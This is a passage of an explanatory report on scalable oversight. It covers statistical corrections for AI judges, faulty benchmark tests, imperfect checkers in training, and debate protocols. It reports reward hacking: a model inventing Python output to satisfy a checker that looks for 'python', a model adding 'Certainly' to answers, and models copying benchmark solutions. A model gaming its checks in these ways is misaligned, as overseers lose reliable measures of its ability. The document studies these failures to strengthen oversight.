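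If the firm sent reviewers only the answers that the judge passed, where all 12 mistakes were, 200 checks would narrow the margin only to about 3.1 points. The firm would also no longer notice if the judge began to fail good answers.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. The method does need a random human sample from the population in question, or a known way to reweight the sample if the mix of items has changed. They tested it on several datasets for which they already had the true values. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the predictions and 449 without them. For a question about gene expression, the reduction was much smaller, from 900 labels to 764. When they treated the predictions as true measurements, the intervals missed the right answer every time.

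Xu and colleagues show that when a judge compares answers in pairs, developers cannot work out its bias from its verdicts without human labels. If the judge tends to prefer longer answers, it may be biased toward length, or the longer answers may really be better. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. In their data, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about which explanation was true. A statistical model will still produce a "debiased" score, but that score depends on the assumptions of the model's designer.

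There are two ways to check whether a judge needs correcting for a bias toward longer answers. One is to collect trusted labels for at least ten items and see whether the correction improves agreement with them. The other is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference must be bias. In such a test, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate version every time. Of fifteen judges, five cheap ones improved considerably after correction, while frontier models did not improve, so it makes sense to test a judge for this bias before correcting it.

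### Why the saving has a limit

In the dam example, the AI judge reduced the number of human checks needed by more than half. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even the best correction reduces the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half.

Their proof has two parts. Let ρ be the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. They first show that no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

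1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many AI verdicts it uses. This assumes that people check a simple random sample and that the method knows nothing about the judge except its verdicts. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge errs at least as often as the model does, which gives the factor of two.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 answers right, and the judge is also right 99% of the time. There are then 100 wrong answers and 100 wrong verdicts. At best, the judge fails all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half of the answers it fails are therefore correct, and only human checks can reveal this. The factor is 1.98. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones, the factor drops to about 1.3. If all 100 of its mistakes are misses, it passes every answer and its verdicts provide no information.

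The dam example can do better because the judge is wrong on 6% of the answers and the model on 16%, so the theorem's condition does not hold. With these numbers ρ² is 0.58, so the limit is 2.4, and the simple correction achieves 2.3. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle make the labels as useful as twenty times as many.

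This matters for recursive reward modeling, which assumes that judging is easier than doing. Where that is true, a judge can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. But as the model's ability approaches the judge's, the largest possible reduction shrinks toward a factor of two, so accurate estimates require more human labels just as the system becomes harder to supervise. The firm can watch for this in its existing sample by comparing how often people overrule the judge with how often they fail the model's answers.

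High agreement between an AI judge and people doesn't guarantee that fewer human checks are needed. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong and the judge fails a random 5%. It will agree with people on 90.5% of the answers and report the correct overall pass rate, yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can misstate a model's score by ten points in either direction. This could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores differ by only one or two points. When Llama-3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it ranked them in the wrong order.

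In their experiments, the possible saving was below a factor of two in almost every case, and often well below it. The clear exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes or no helped a little. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on the relative accuracy of judge and model. It also applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the system they grade.

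### Estimating the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference treats the judge as a black box. Some newer methods instead estimate the judge's detection rate (the share of bad answers it rejects) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good answers it rejects). These rates are useful in themselves, since a judge that misses bad answers needs a different remedy from one that rejects good ones.

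Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use them to test whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. If the limit is α, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, a system exactly at the limit would make the judge fail a share

f + (t − f)α

of its answers. The system passes the test if the judge fails clearly fewer than that. How much fewer depends on how many human labels went into estimating t and f. With few labels, the test becomes stricter, which keeps the chance of approving an unsafe system at about 5%.

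In the dam example, 32 of the 200 answers were bad and the judge caught 20 of them, so t is 62.5%, and f is 0. Suppose the firm accepts a failure rate of up to 20%. At that rate, the judge would fail 12.5% of the answers. After the allowance for uncertainty, the system passes only if the judge fails fewer than about 9.6%. The judge failed 10%, so the system does not pass. The 200 human verdicts alone are not enough to approve it either. Prediction-powered inference puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 18.8%, which is low enough to approve the system.

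This is one example with convenient numbers, but Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. Prediction-powered inference was usually more likely to approve a system that deserved it. Their own test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good enough. Both methods did much worse than a test given the judge's true error rates, which shows how much uncertainty comes from estimating those rates with a small sample. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations can break down when failures are rare.

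In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to close part of that gap. Their method estimates the failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate together, and uses the human labels to rule out implausible values for the last two. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. A version that stratified the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest.

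Restricting the judge's error rates to an allowed range introduces some bias, and if the range is wrong, the estimate stays wrong however much data arrives. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. At a true failure rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate distorts the result 99 times as much as the same error in the detection rate. The experiments in both papers used small, older models, such as a system with half a billion parameters and a judge with eight billion, so they are better evidence about the statistical methods than about the accuracy of current judges.

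Selecting items more carefully can also reduce the number of human labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how well an AI judge's scores track human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets and has several other models score the items. It then sends people the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole collection. Compared with a single random sample, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and required 32.5% fewer human labels. In a medical example, it saved about $1,000.

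The method assumes that a subset typical for the other models is also typical for people. It worked on the datasets tested, but it could fail where the models share a blind spot, which is where an overseer most needs human labels. The saving may be worth the risk for routine monitoring, but a plain random sample is safer for deciding whether to trust the judge at all.

### Human labels in a large training dataset

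Some developers use human labels to steer AI labeling rather than to measure it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and kept 26 million to train reward models.

The work had two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, people verified a "gold" set and language models labeled a "silver" set. Before labeling a pair, the language models received similar pairs with human labels. In every round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs to label in the next round. The second stage involved no human labeling. Reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions of pairs, and language models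 decided the cases where a reward model disagreed with the existing label.

The resulting eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Human labels seem to have mattered a great deal. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them alone.

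The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, it rose by 3.2. The 0.4 may mean nothing, because the batches of data being compared already differed by up to 0.6 points, but those differences are unlikely to explain the larger gain. The results suggest that a hurried human label may be little better than an AI one. The use of AI assistants also makes it harder to tell how independent the better labels were.

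Liu and colleagues used the gold set to select reward models and to decide what to label next, so it is not a fresh check in the sense used here. It also can't be used to estimate the error rate of the 26 million pairs, because they sought out hard cases. They kept a separate set of human labels, which did not influence the process, for a sanity check after each round. Anyone copying this approach should also keep a separate set, and should draw it at random from the final data.

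### When the reviewers disagree

All of these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Dorner and colleagues put agreement between AI judges and experts at 85% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts compared in pairs. Whether that is good depends on how often two experts agree with each other. If they also agree 85% of the time, an AI judge can hardly be expected to do better.

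Suppose two of the firm's reviewers agree on 85% of the answers they both judge. If they err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 8% of the time. Suppose also that the AI judge is perfect and that 90% of the answers are correct. Among 200 answers, such a reviewer would wrongly fail about 14 good ones and wrongly pass about two bad ones. This is close to the dam example, where people failed 12 answers that the judge had passed and passed none that it had failed. The corrected rate of 84% could therefore be wrong, and the AI judge's original 90% could be right.

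With only one human verdict on each of the 200 answers, the firm can't tell whether the AI judge is flawed or the reviewers were careless. It should have someone re-examine the 12 disputed answers and a random sample of the other 188, with the source pages open and without knowing who gave which verdict. Rechecking only the disputed answers would favor the judge, because reviewers' mistakes that match its verdicts would never be rechecked.

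Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers pass. Two reviewers who each pass 84% of the answers at random will agree 73% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For 85% agreement, κ is about 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 50 answers judged twice, the 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. High agreement also does not prove that the reviewers are right, since they can make the same mistakes.

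Experts sometimes disagree even when none of them has been careless. Whether a safety margin is "adequate" may have no single right answer, unlike whether chapter 3 copied a gauge reading correctly. Feng and colleagues assume a single true verdict for every answer, and they say that subjective tasks would need a model in which the truth is hidden and human labels are noisy signs of it. Unell and colleagues allow the human score to be the average of several raters. For the firm, this would mean estimating what share of qualified engineers would accept an answer. A sample can measure that share, which is more useful than a majority vote because a majority vote treats a 5–4 split the same as a 9–0 one. If the firm can collect 200 verdicts, it will usually estimate the average share better by getting one verdict on each of 200 answers than four on each of 50. It still needs some repeated verdicts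 to see how much the engineers disagree.

The result then depends on who the experts are. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on the decisions of European executives, states that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. An organization that expects to repeat its checks should keep some of the same reviewers and record who judged what.

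When experts are scarce, developers may let a model fill in the missing labels, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) openly describes. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those experts labeled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another from the same family. Only the 15 human-scored cases can reveal a mistake common to that family, and even if none of them did, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 18%.

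## Using executable tests, formal proofs and later outcomes as checks

Parts of the dam report do not need a panel of reviewers. A program can recalculate the flood estimate from the gauge data for every report, not only for a sample. Such checks are the best hope against rare and serious errors, which no practical number of human checks can rule out. But somebody has to decide what the program should check, and a mistake in that decision recurs every time the program runs.

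The table compares four sources of such checks. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A simulator runs a similar test in a model of the world.

| Source | What it certifies | What it leaves unchecked | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test or simulator | The expected result on the cases it ran | All other cases, and whether the expectation was right | Writing good cases | Accepts wrong work, or rejects correct work that looks different |
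| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement says what people meant | Putting the question and the proof into a formal language | Proves the wrong statement |
| Held-out answer | The final answer matches the key | The reasoning behind the answer | Expert time to write the key | The key is wrong, or the matching program misreads a correct answer |
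| Later outcome | What happened in one case | Why it happened, and what would have happened otherwise | Waiting | Too few outcomes, or luck |

Ding and Wang (2026) point out in *Grounded Scaling* that a simulator can produce only situations its designers anticipated, and that the gap between simulator and reality shows up only in expensive real trials. For example, if the gates of a simulated spillway always open, the simulation will never show what happens when driftwood jams them. Ding and Wang also acknowledge successes, such as robots that practiced in simulation and then walked over rough ground.

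### Tests that reject correct work

The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

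In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that those experts missed. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct patch could lack. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working patch failed if it used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

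OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and arrived at 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed. A random sample of the other 445 tasks could have been used to estimate how many it missed.

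The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed an undocumented name, reproduced the original fix from its training data, or passed a test too weak to detect its mistake.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes through, get less attention because people rarely complain when a patch passes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents reported such tests in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers reported them in 9.4%.

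Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, compare 33 studies of this problem. In one, researchers ran all of the projects' available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and found that 68 (7.8%) were wrong. They also ran each patch and the original human fix on the same new inputs, and 260 patches behaved differently. The developer tests had missed 215 of these. When people inspected 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the human fix is therefore a reason to inspect a patch more closely, but treating it as an error would penalize patches that solve the problem another way.

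*UTBoost* (2025) used extra tests to find tasks whose original tests were inadequate. On 23 such tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, 170 of 599 accepted patches (28%) were wrong. On 26 in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong. These rates apply only to tasks with tests already known to be weak. The project also found mistakes in the program that reads the test logs. Such mistakes can cause a patch to be recorded as passing when it hasn't passed its tests, and correcting them changed the recorded result for 64 patches in one set and 79 in the other.

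*SWE-ABS* (2026) calls passing the developers' tests necessary but not sufficient for correctness. OpenAI's audits show that passing is often not necessary either, because the tests can reject correct patches. To strengthen the tests, *SWE-ABS* first adds tests for code that the existing ones never exercise. It then creates wrong patches that still pass and adds tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. But tests added to catch wrong patches can easily reject correct ones too. Before the main evaluation, the researchers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded behavior peculiar to the reference patch.

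Some tests avoid this problem because they need no reference answer. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, a check for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. In the dam report, the water flowing into the reservoir must equal the water flowing out plus the change in storage, whatever the right flood estimate is.

### Tests that the system writes for itself

Coding agents often write their own tests because nobody has written one for a new problem. Suppose an agent treats a gauge's readings as feet when they are in meters. Its program converts the readings wrongly, and its test checks for the same wrong value, so the program passes. Rerunning the test can't reveal this shared error, because the program and the test rely on the same false assumption.

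Wu and colleagues measured how often patches that pass AI-written tests fail a benchmark's hidden tests, using 449 tasks. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches, 229 passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. The models then revised their patches using the results of the AI-written tests. Afterwards, 251 of Claude's patches passed those tests, but 64 of them failed the hidden ones. The number of passing patches rose by 22 and the number of false passes by 14, so most of the apparent improvement was not real. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

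A common but weak check on a new test is to confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the correct fix. On a benchmark of 619 tasks, the best system's tests met this requirement 59.3% of the time, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one only 9.2% of the time. The second requirement is strict, and the benchmark's own tests determined which patches counted as correct, so some of the tests counted as failures may have judged the patches correctly.

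Someone who has not seen the system's solution should write down the expected result, based on the requirements. A second model is a poor substitute for that person because even models from different companies share many errors. The system's own tests can still help find bugs during development, but once a test result has influenced the patch, it is no longer a fresh check.

### Proofs and the statements they prove

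A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or models write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step. This check works even when the proof is too long for anyone to read, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. The kernel could have a bug, but a mistake in the statement is a much bigger worry.

Suppose the firm wants a proof that its control software never lets the reservoir rise above a safe level. The formal statement covers every inflow that meets two conditions. If the conditions accidentally contradict each other, no inflow meets both, and the statement is true of any software. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't show that the software keeps the reservoir at a safe level. A reviewer can catch this by asking for one realistic inflow that meets both conditions.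 She should also check which unproved assumptions the proof relies on, since Lean allows users to add their own.

Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to distort research. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. One of these studies audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were trivially true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them.

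A model can misread a question when translating it into formal language, just as it can when writing a test. In one system that translated answers automatically and then tried to prove them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Most of the remaining errors probably arose in translation, since the kernel is unlikely to have caused them. Even so, when the researchers used this system to decide whether to reward a model's most common answer, training worked about as well as with the true answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with the proof check and 35.56 with the true answers.

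In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician checking a result that has a Lean proof must compare the formal theorem and its definitions with the manuscript's claim, but must referee the whole argument if there is no Lean proof. A single error rate for all 722 would therefore mean little, and anyone who samples them should treat the two groups separately.

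For long arguments without a formal proof, people can check one alleged error at a time. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight models pose mathematics questions and criticize each other's answers. A critic had to point to something specific, such as a counterexample or a faulty step, and judges ruled only on that point. A confirmed error proves the answer wrong. If the critics find no error, the answer may still contain one, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. People reviewed only the cases in which the AI judges disagreed, so they would not have seen an error that all the judges shared.

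### Held-out answers

Checking answers against a key takes little work once the key exists, but both the key and the program that does the comparison can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based matching program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

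Rule-based matching isn't always reliable. Researchers found one program that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Results also depend heavily on a checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, though every answer was mathematically identical to the key. Matching the key also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since a model can reach the right flood estimate through two mistakes that cancel out.

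The system being tested must not have access to the answer keys or scorers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Later outcomes can reveal mistakes in assumptions that the tests, the simulator and the reviewers all share. The firm could seal its system's forecast of next spring's highest reservoir level, then compare it with the measurement. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the system cannot have seen the result during training.

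The drawback of checking against later outcomes is the delay. Ding and Wang note that self-improvement that depends on physical trials can go no faster than the slowest trial it needs. By the time a forecast resolves, the firm may have replaced the model that made it, and the result would then be evidence about the older model and the people who trusted it.

The firm also needs many forecasts. If the system gives a probability of 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, the firm needs about 70 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a 5% significance test. Forecasts for ten dams in one valley are far from independent, because one wet spring affects them all.

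Some outcomes are never observed. If the firm rejects the plan to raise the water level, it will not find out whether the dam would have held. If it approves the plan and the dam stands for ten years without a major flood, it will have learned little about whether the dam would survive one.

Repeating an experiment has similar limits. A replication with 80% statistical power will miss a real effect one time in five, so one failure doesn't prove the effect is absent. A successful replication that uses the same badly calibrated instrument may only reproduce the original error.

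### What faulty checkers do to training

Developers can use the four sources to measure a system or to train it. Training is riskier because the system changes in response to the checker's mistakes. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a theory of this method for a checker that errs at random. The important quantity is

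J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their model p changes over time at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a lower J only makes this slower. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over.

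Experiments with random errors give broadly similar results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for the whole group of answers to a question. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The uncertainty is larger than these losses, and at 20% the true loss could be almost three points. A reversal flips the direction of learning, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. Training therefore still pushes the model the right way on average as long as p is below one half.

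Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given a question, but real checkers tend to repeat the same mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding one consistent flaw at a time to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

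The worst case was a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write something resembling Python code and make up the output, and it lost its ability to do the sums. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to otherwise normal answers and stopped improving too early.

Gupta and Joshi collected the following scores. The rows come from different models and tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

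| Flaw in the checker | Score without the flaw | Score with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses its verdicts on a random 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Random errors with J = 0.3, mostly false rejections | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Random errors with J = 0.3, mostly false acceptances | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Ordinary false rejections by a rule-based mathematics checker | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 85.6 | 64.3 |
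| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 85.6 | 0.6 |

Accepting a wrong answer is usually a more dangerous error than rejecting a right one, but the danger depends on whether the model can find the flaw in the check and trigger it again. In one study, weak unit tests raised the training score by 8.4 points while accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. The model never learned to exploit the weak tests, and the number of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps. The weak tests did not harm the model, but they made the training score overstate its ability.

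The flaw most relevant to recursive oversight is probably an answer key that contains the model's own mistakes, as a key written by a similar model would. Such keys reduced accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

Developers can try to correct for a checker's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the training signal using estimates of the checker's error rates. A small model rechecks some rejected answers to keep a running estimate of false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, this added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It did not help against an answer key that contained the model's own mistakes, even when the developers knew the true error rates.

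Another remedy is to use a correct checker some of the time. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using one every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using one every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Few projects could collect human judgments at that rate, so finding and removing the flaw is much better. These results come from a narrow set of experiments, though, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

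### Can a deterministic environment anchor self-improvement?

Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, argue that self-improving systems need environments that behave predictably, which they call deterministic. In such an environment, the same query gets the same answer, search results are ranked by relevance, responses arrive within a known time, and an independent channel can confirm each answer. Their main example is commerce, Alibaba's own business, where a payment either clears or doesn't. They concede that the case is weaker in other fields.

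They start by observing that models can produce unlimited text but cannot supply outside confirmation that it is true, even with more computing power. They add that unreliable environments make long tasks likely to fail. If an environment responds correctly with probability δ at each of k steps, the whole task succeeds with probability only δ<sup>k</sup>.

They conclude that improving the environment brings exponential gains, while improving the model brings at best linear gains. This does not follow from their formula. If the model gets each step right with probability a, the task succeeds with probability (aδ)<sup>k</sup>, so improvements to a and δ compound in the same way.

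The main objection is that training converges on whatever the checker rewards. A cleared payment shows that a customer paid for a spillway gate, not that the gate works. Ding and Wang take this problem seriously and prove a bound on it. If the outcomes reported by the checker differ from the true ones by at most ε (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions), and no reward is larger than C in size, then the measured and true average rewards can differ by at most

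C√(2ε).

With C = 1, a mismatch of 0.02 allows a gap of 0.2. Reducing the gap to 0.02 requires a mismatch a hundred times smaller.

The bound is correct, but it needs the value of ε for the outputs the system produces after training. A value measured beforehand can be far too low, because training moves the system toward the checker's mistakes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even where the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A consistent checker can make this worse. In the same experiments, the model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time, so a perfectly repeatable mistake was easier to learn than an erratic one. Ding and Wang's definition addresses this by requiring responses to be correct as well as repeatable, but meeting it then depends mostly on the independent channel, which someone still has to show is correct.

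The claim that self-improvement needs outside confirmation has stronger support. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a model learned from its own majority votes. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps, while the training score kept rising. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

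### A procedure for choosing a check

1. Split the task into claims and write down what would show each one to be false. "The dam is safe" is too vague to test. "The spillway can carry the 1954 flood" is not.

2. If a program can compute the answer, use an executable test. Someone other than the system should derive the expected result from the requirements. Add checks that need no reference answer, such as the water balance.

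3. If the claim must hold in every case and has a precise mathematical form, ask for a machine-checked proof. Have a subject expert read the formal statement, and ask for a realistic example that meets all of its assumptions.

4. If the answer is short and experts already know it, use a held-out key. Have people review a random sample of the matches and mismatches.

5. If only time can settle the claim, record the forecast, the deadline and the rule for deciding who was right. Until then, rely on human judgment and prefer decisions that the firm can reverse.

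6. If none of these fits, as with the question whether a safety margin is adequate, use a random sample of human judgments.

7. Before relying on any automatic check, measure both of its error rates. Give it correct solutions that look unlike the reference and wrong ones that someone designed to pass. If it accepts none of 60 wrong solutions, its false-acceptance rate could still be almost 5%, and higher still for tricks that nobody thought to include.

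8. If the check also serves as a training signal, measure its error rates again on the system's newest outputs, using a second check that plays no part in training. When the training score rises and the second check shows no improvement, stop training and read the answers that the first check has begun to accept.

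## Placing a small number of human judgments inside an oversight protocol

Random human checks can estimate an error rate, but they rarely find a particular mistake. If the dam report's conclusion depends on a single wrong answer among 10,000, 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding it. An oversight protocol can use people's time better by having a model point to the answer that a person should check.

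Theorists model the people in such a protocol as a human oracle, a function that answers questions. Because each query takes human effort, they ask how many are needed to settle a long computation. In some settings one human answer is enough, however long the computation is. But these results hold only under conditions on the models, the computation and the people, which are often hard to meet.

### Cross-examination

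In the debates described earlier, the two models work down from a conclusion to a disputed detail, whereas cross-examination goes directly to the detail.

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation and its result. She cannot change anything afterwards.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
3. The verifier checks that step and ignores all the others. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

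Suppose Alice calculates a flood estimate in a thousand steps and adds two figures wrongly at step 212. If the later steps are all correct given the wrong sum, Bob has to name step 212, because any later step would pass the check. The verifier does not have to check whether the two figures were right, because if they were wrong, Bob should have named an earlier step. Whenever Alice's final result is wrong, at least one step does not follow from its inputs, so there is always an error for an honest Bob to find.

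Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the cost of such protocols by their debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the verifier must read to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates with two inputs each. The verifier reads the number of the gate that Bob names, then three bits of Alice's record: the gate's two inputs and its output. This gives

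bits read ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(number of gates) + 3.

A circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates (about a million) needs at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits, 20 of which only specify where the verifier should look. A circuit a thousand times larger needs about ten more bits.

Alternatively, the debaters can start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit of the original data. The verifier reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one bit of the data. This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit a thousand levels deep would require reading 1,001 bits.

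If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, no protocol can let the verifier read fewer than log<sub>2</sub> n bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing the bits at random lowers this bound by at most three bits, even if the verifier may err a third of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that every problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to log n. In their conclusion, they estimate that the verifier needs to read around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how complex the problem is. This estimate is too low, because their own formula gives about 63 bits for a computation with 10<sup>18</sup> gates.

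These figures count bits inspected, not hours of expert work. Anyone can check an AND gate in a second, but an engineer could need a week to produce one bit of the dam report, such as whether a crack in the concrete is harmless. The circuits in the 2026 paper contain no human judgments, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how asking people questions would change the count.

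### When the steps are human judgments

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate protocol in which any step of the computation can be a question to a person. The debaters predict the person's answers from what they have learned about human judgment, and the verifier asks a real person only about the step that one debater disputes. If people always give the same answer to the same question, a constant number of human answers is enough for a computation of any length.

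The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because the verifier does very little work and an honest debater does little more than carry out the computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters and the verifier may also question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. In practice, this can mean running the same model with the earlier messages removed. A dishonest debater's copies then have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others have said.

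In this scheme, people answer questions only during training. When the system is in use, Alice's answer stands unless Bob objects. An operator who wants fresh checks after deployment has to add them separately.

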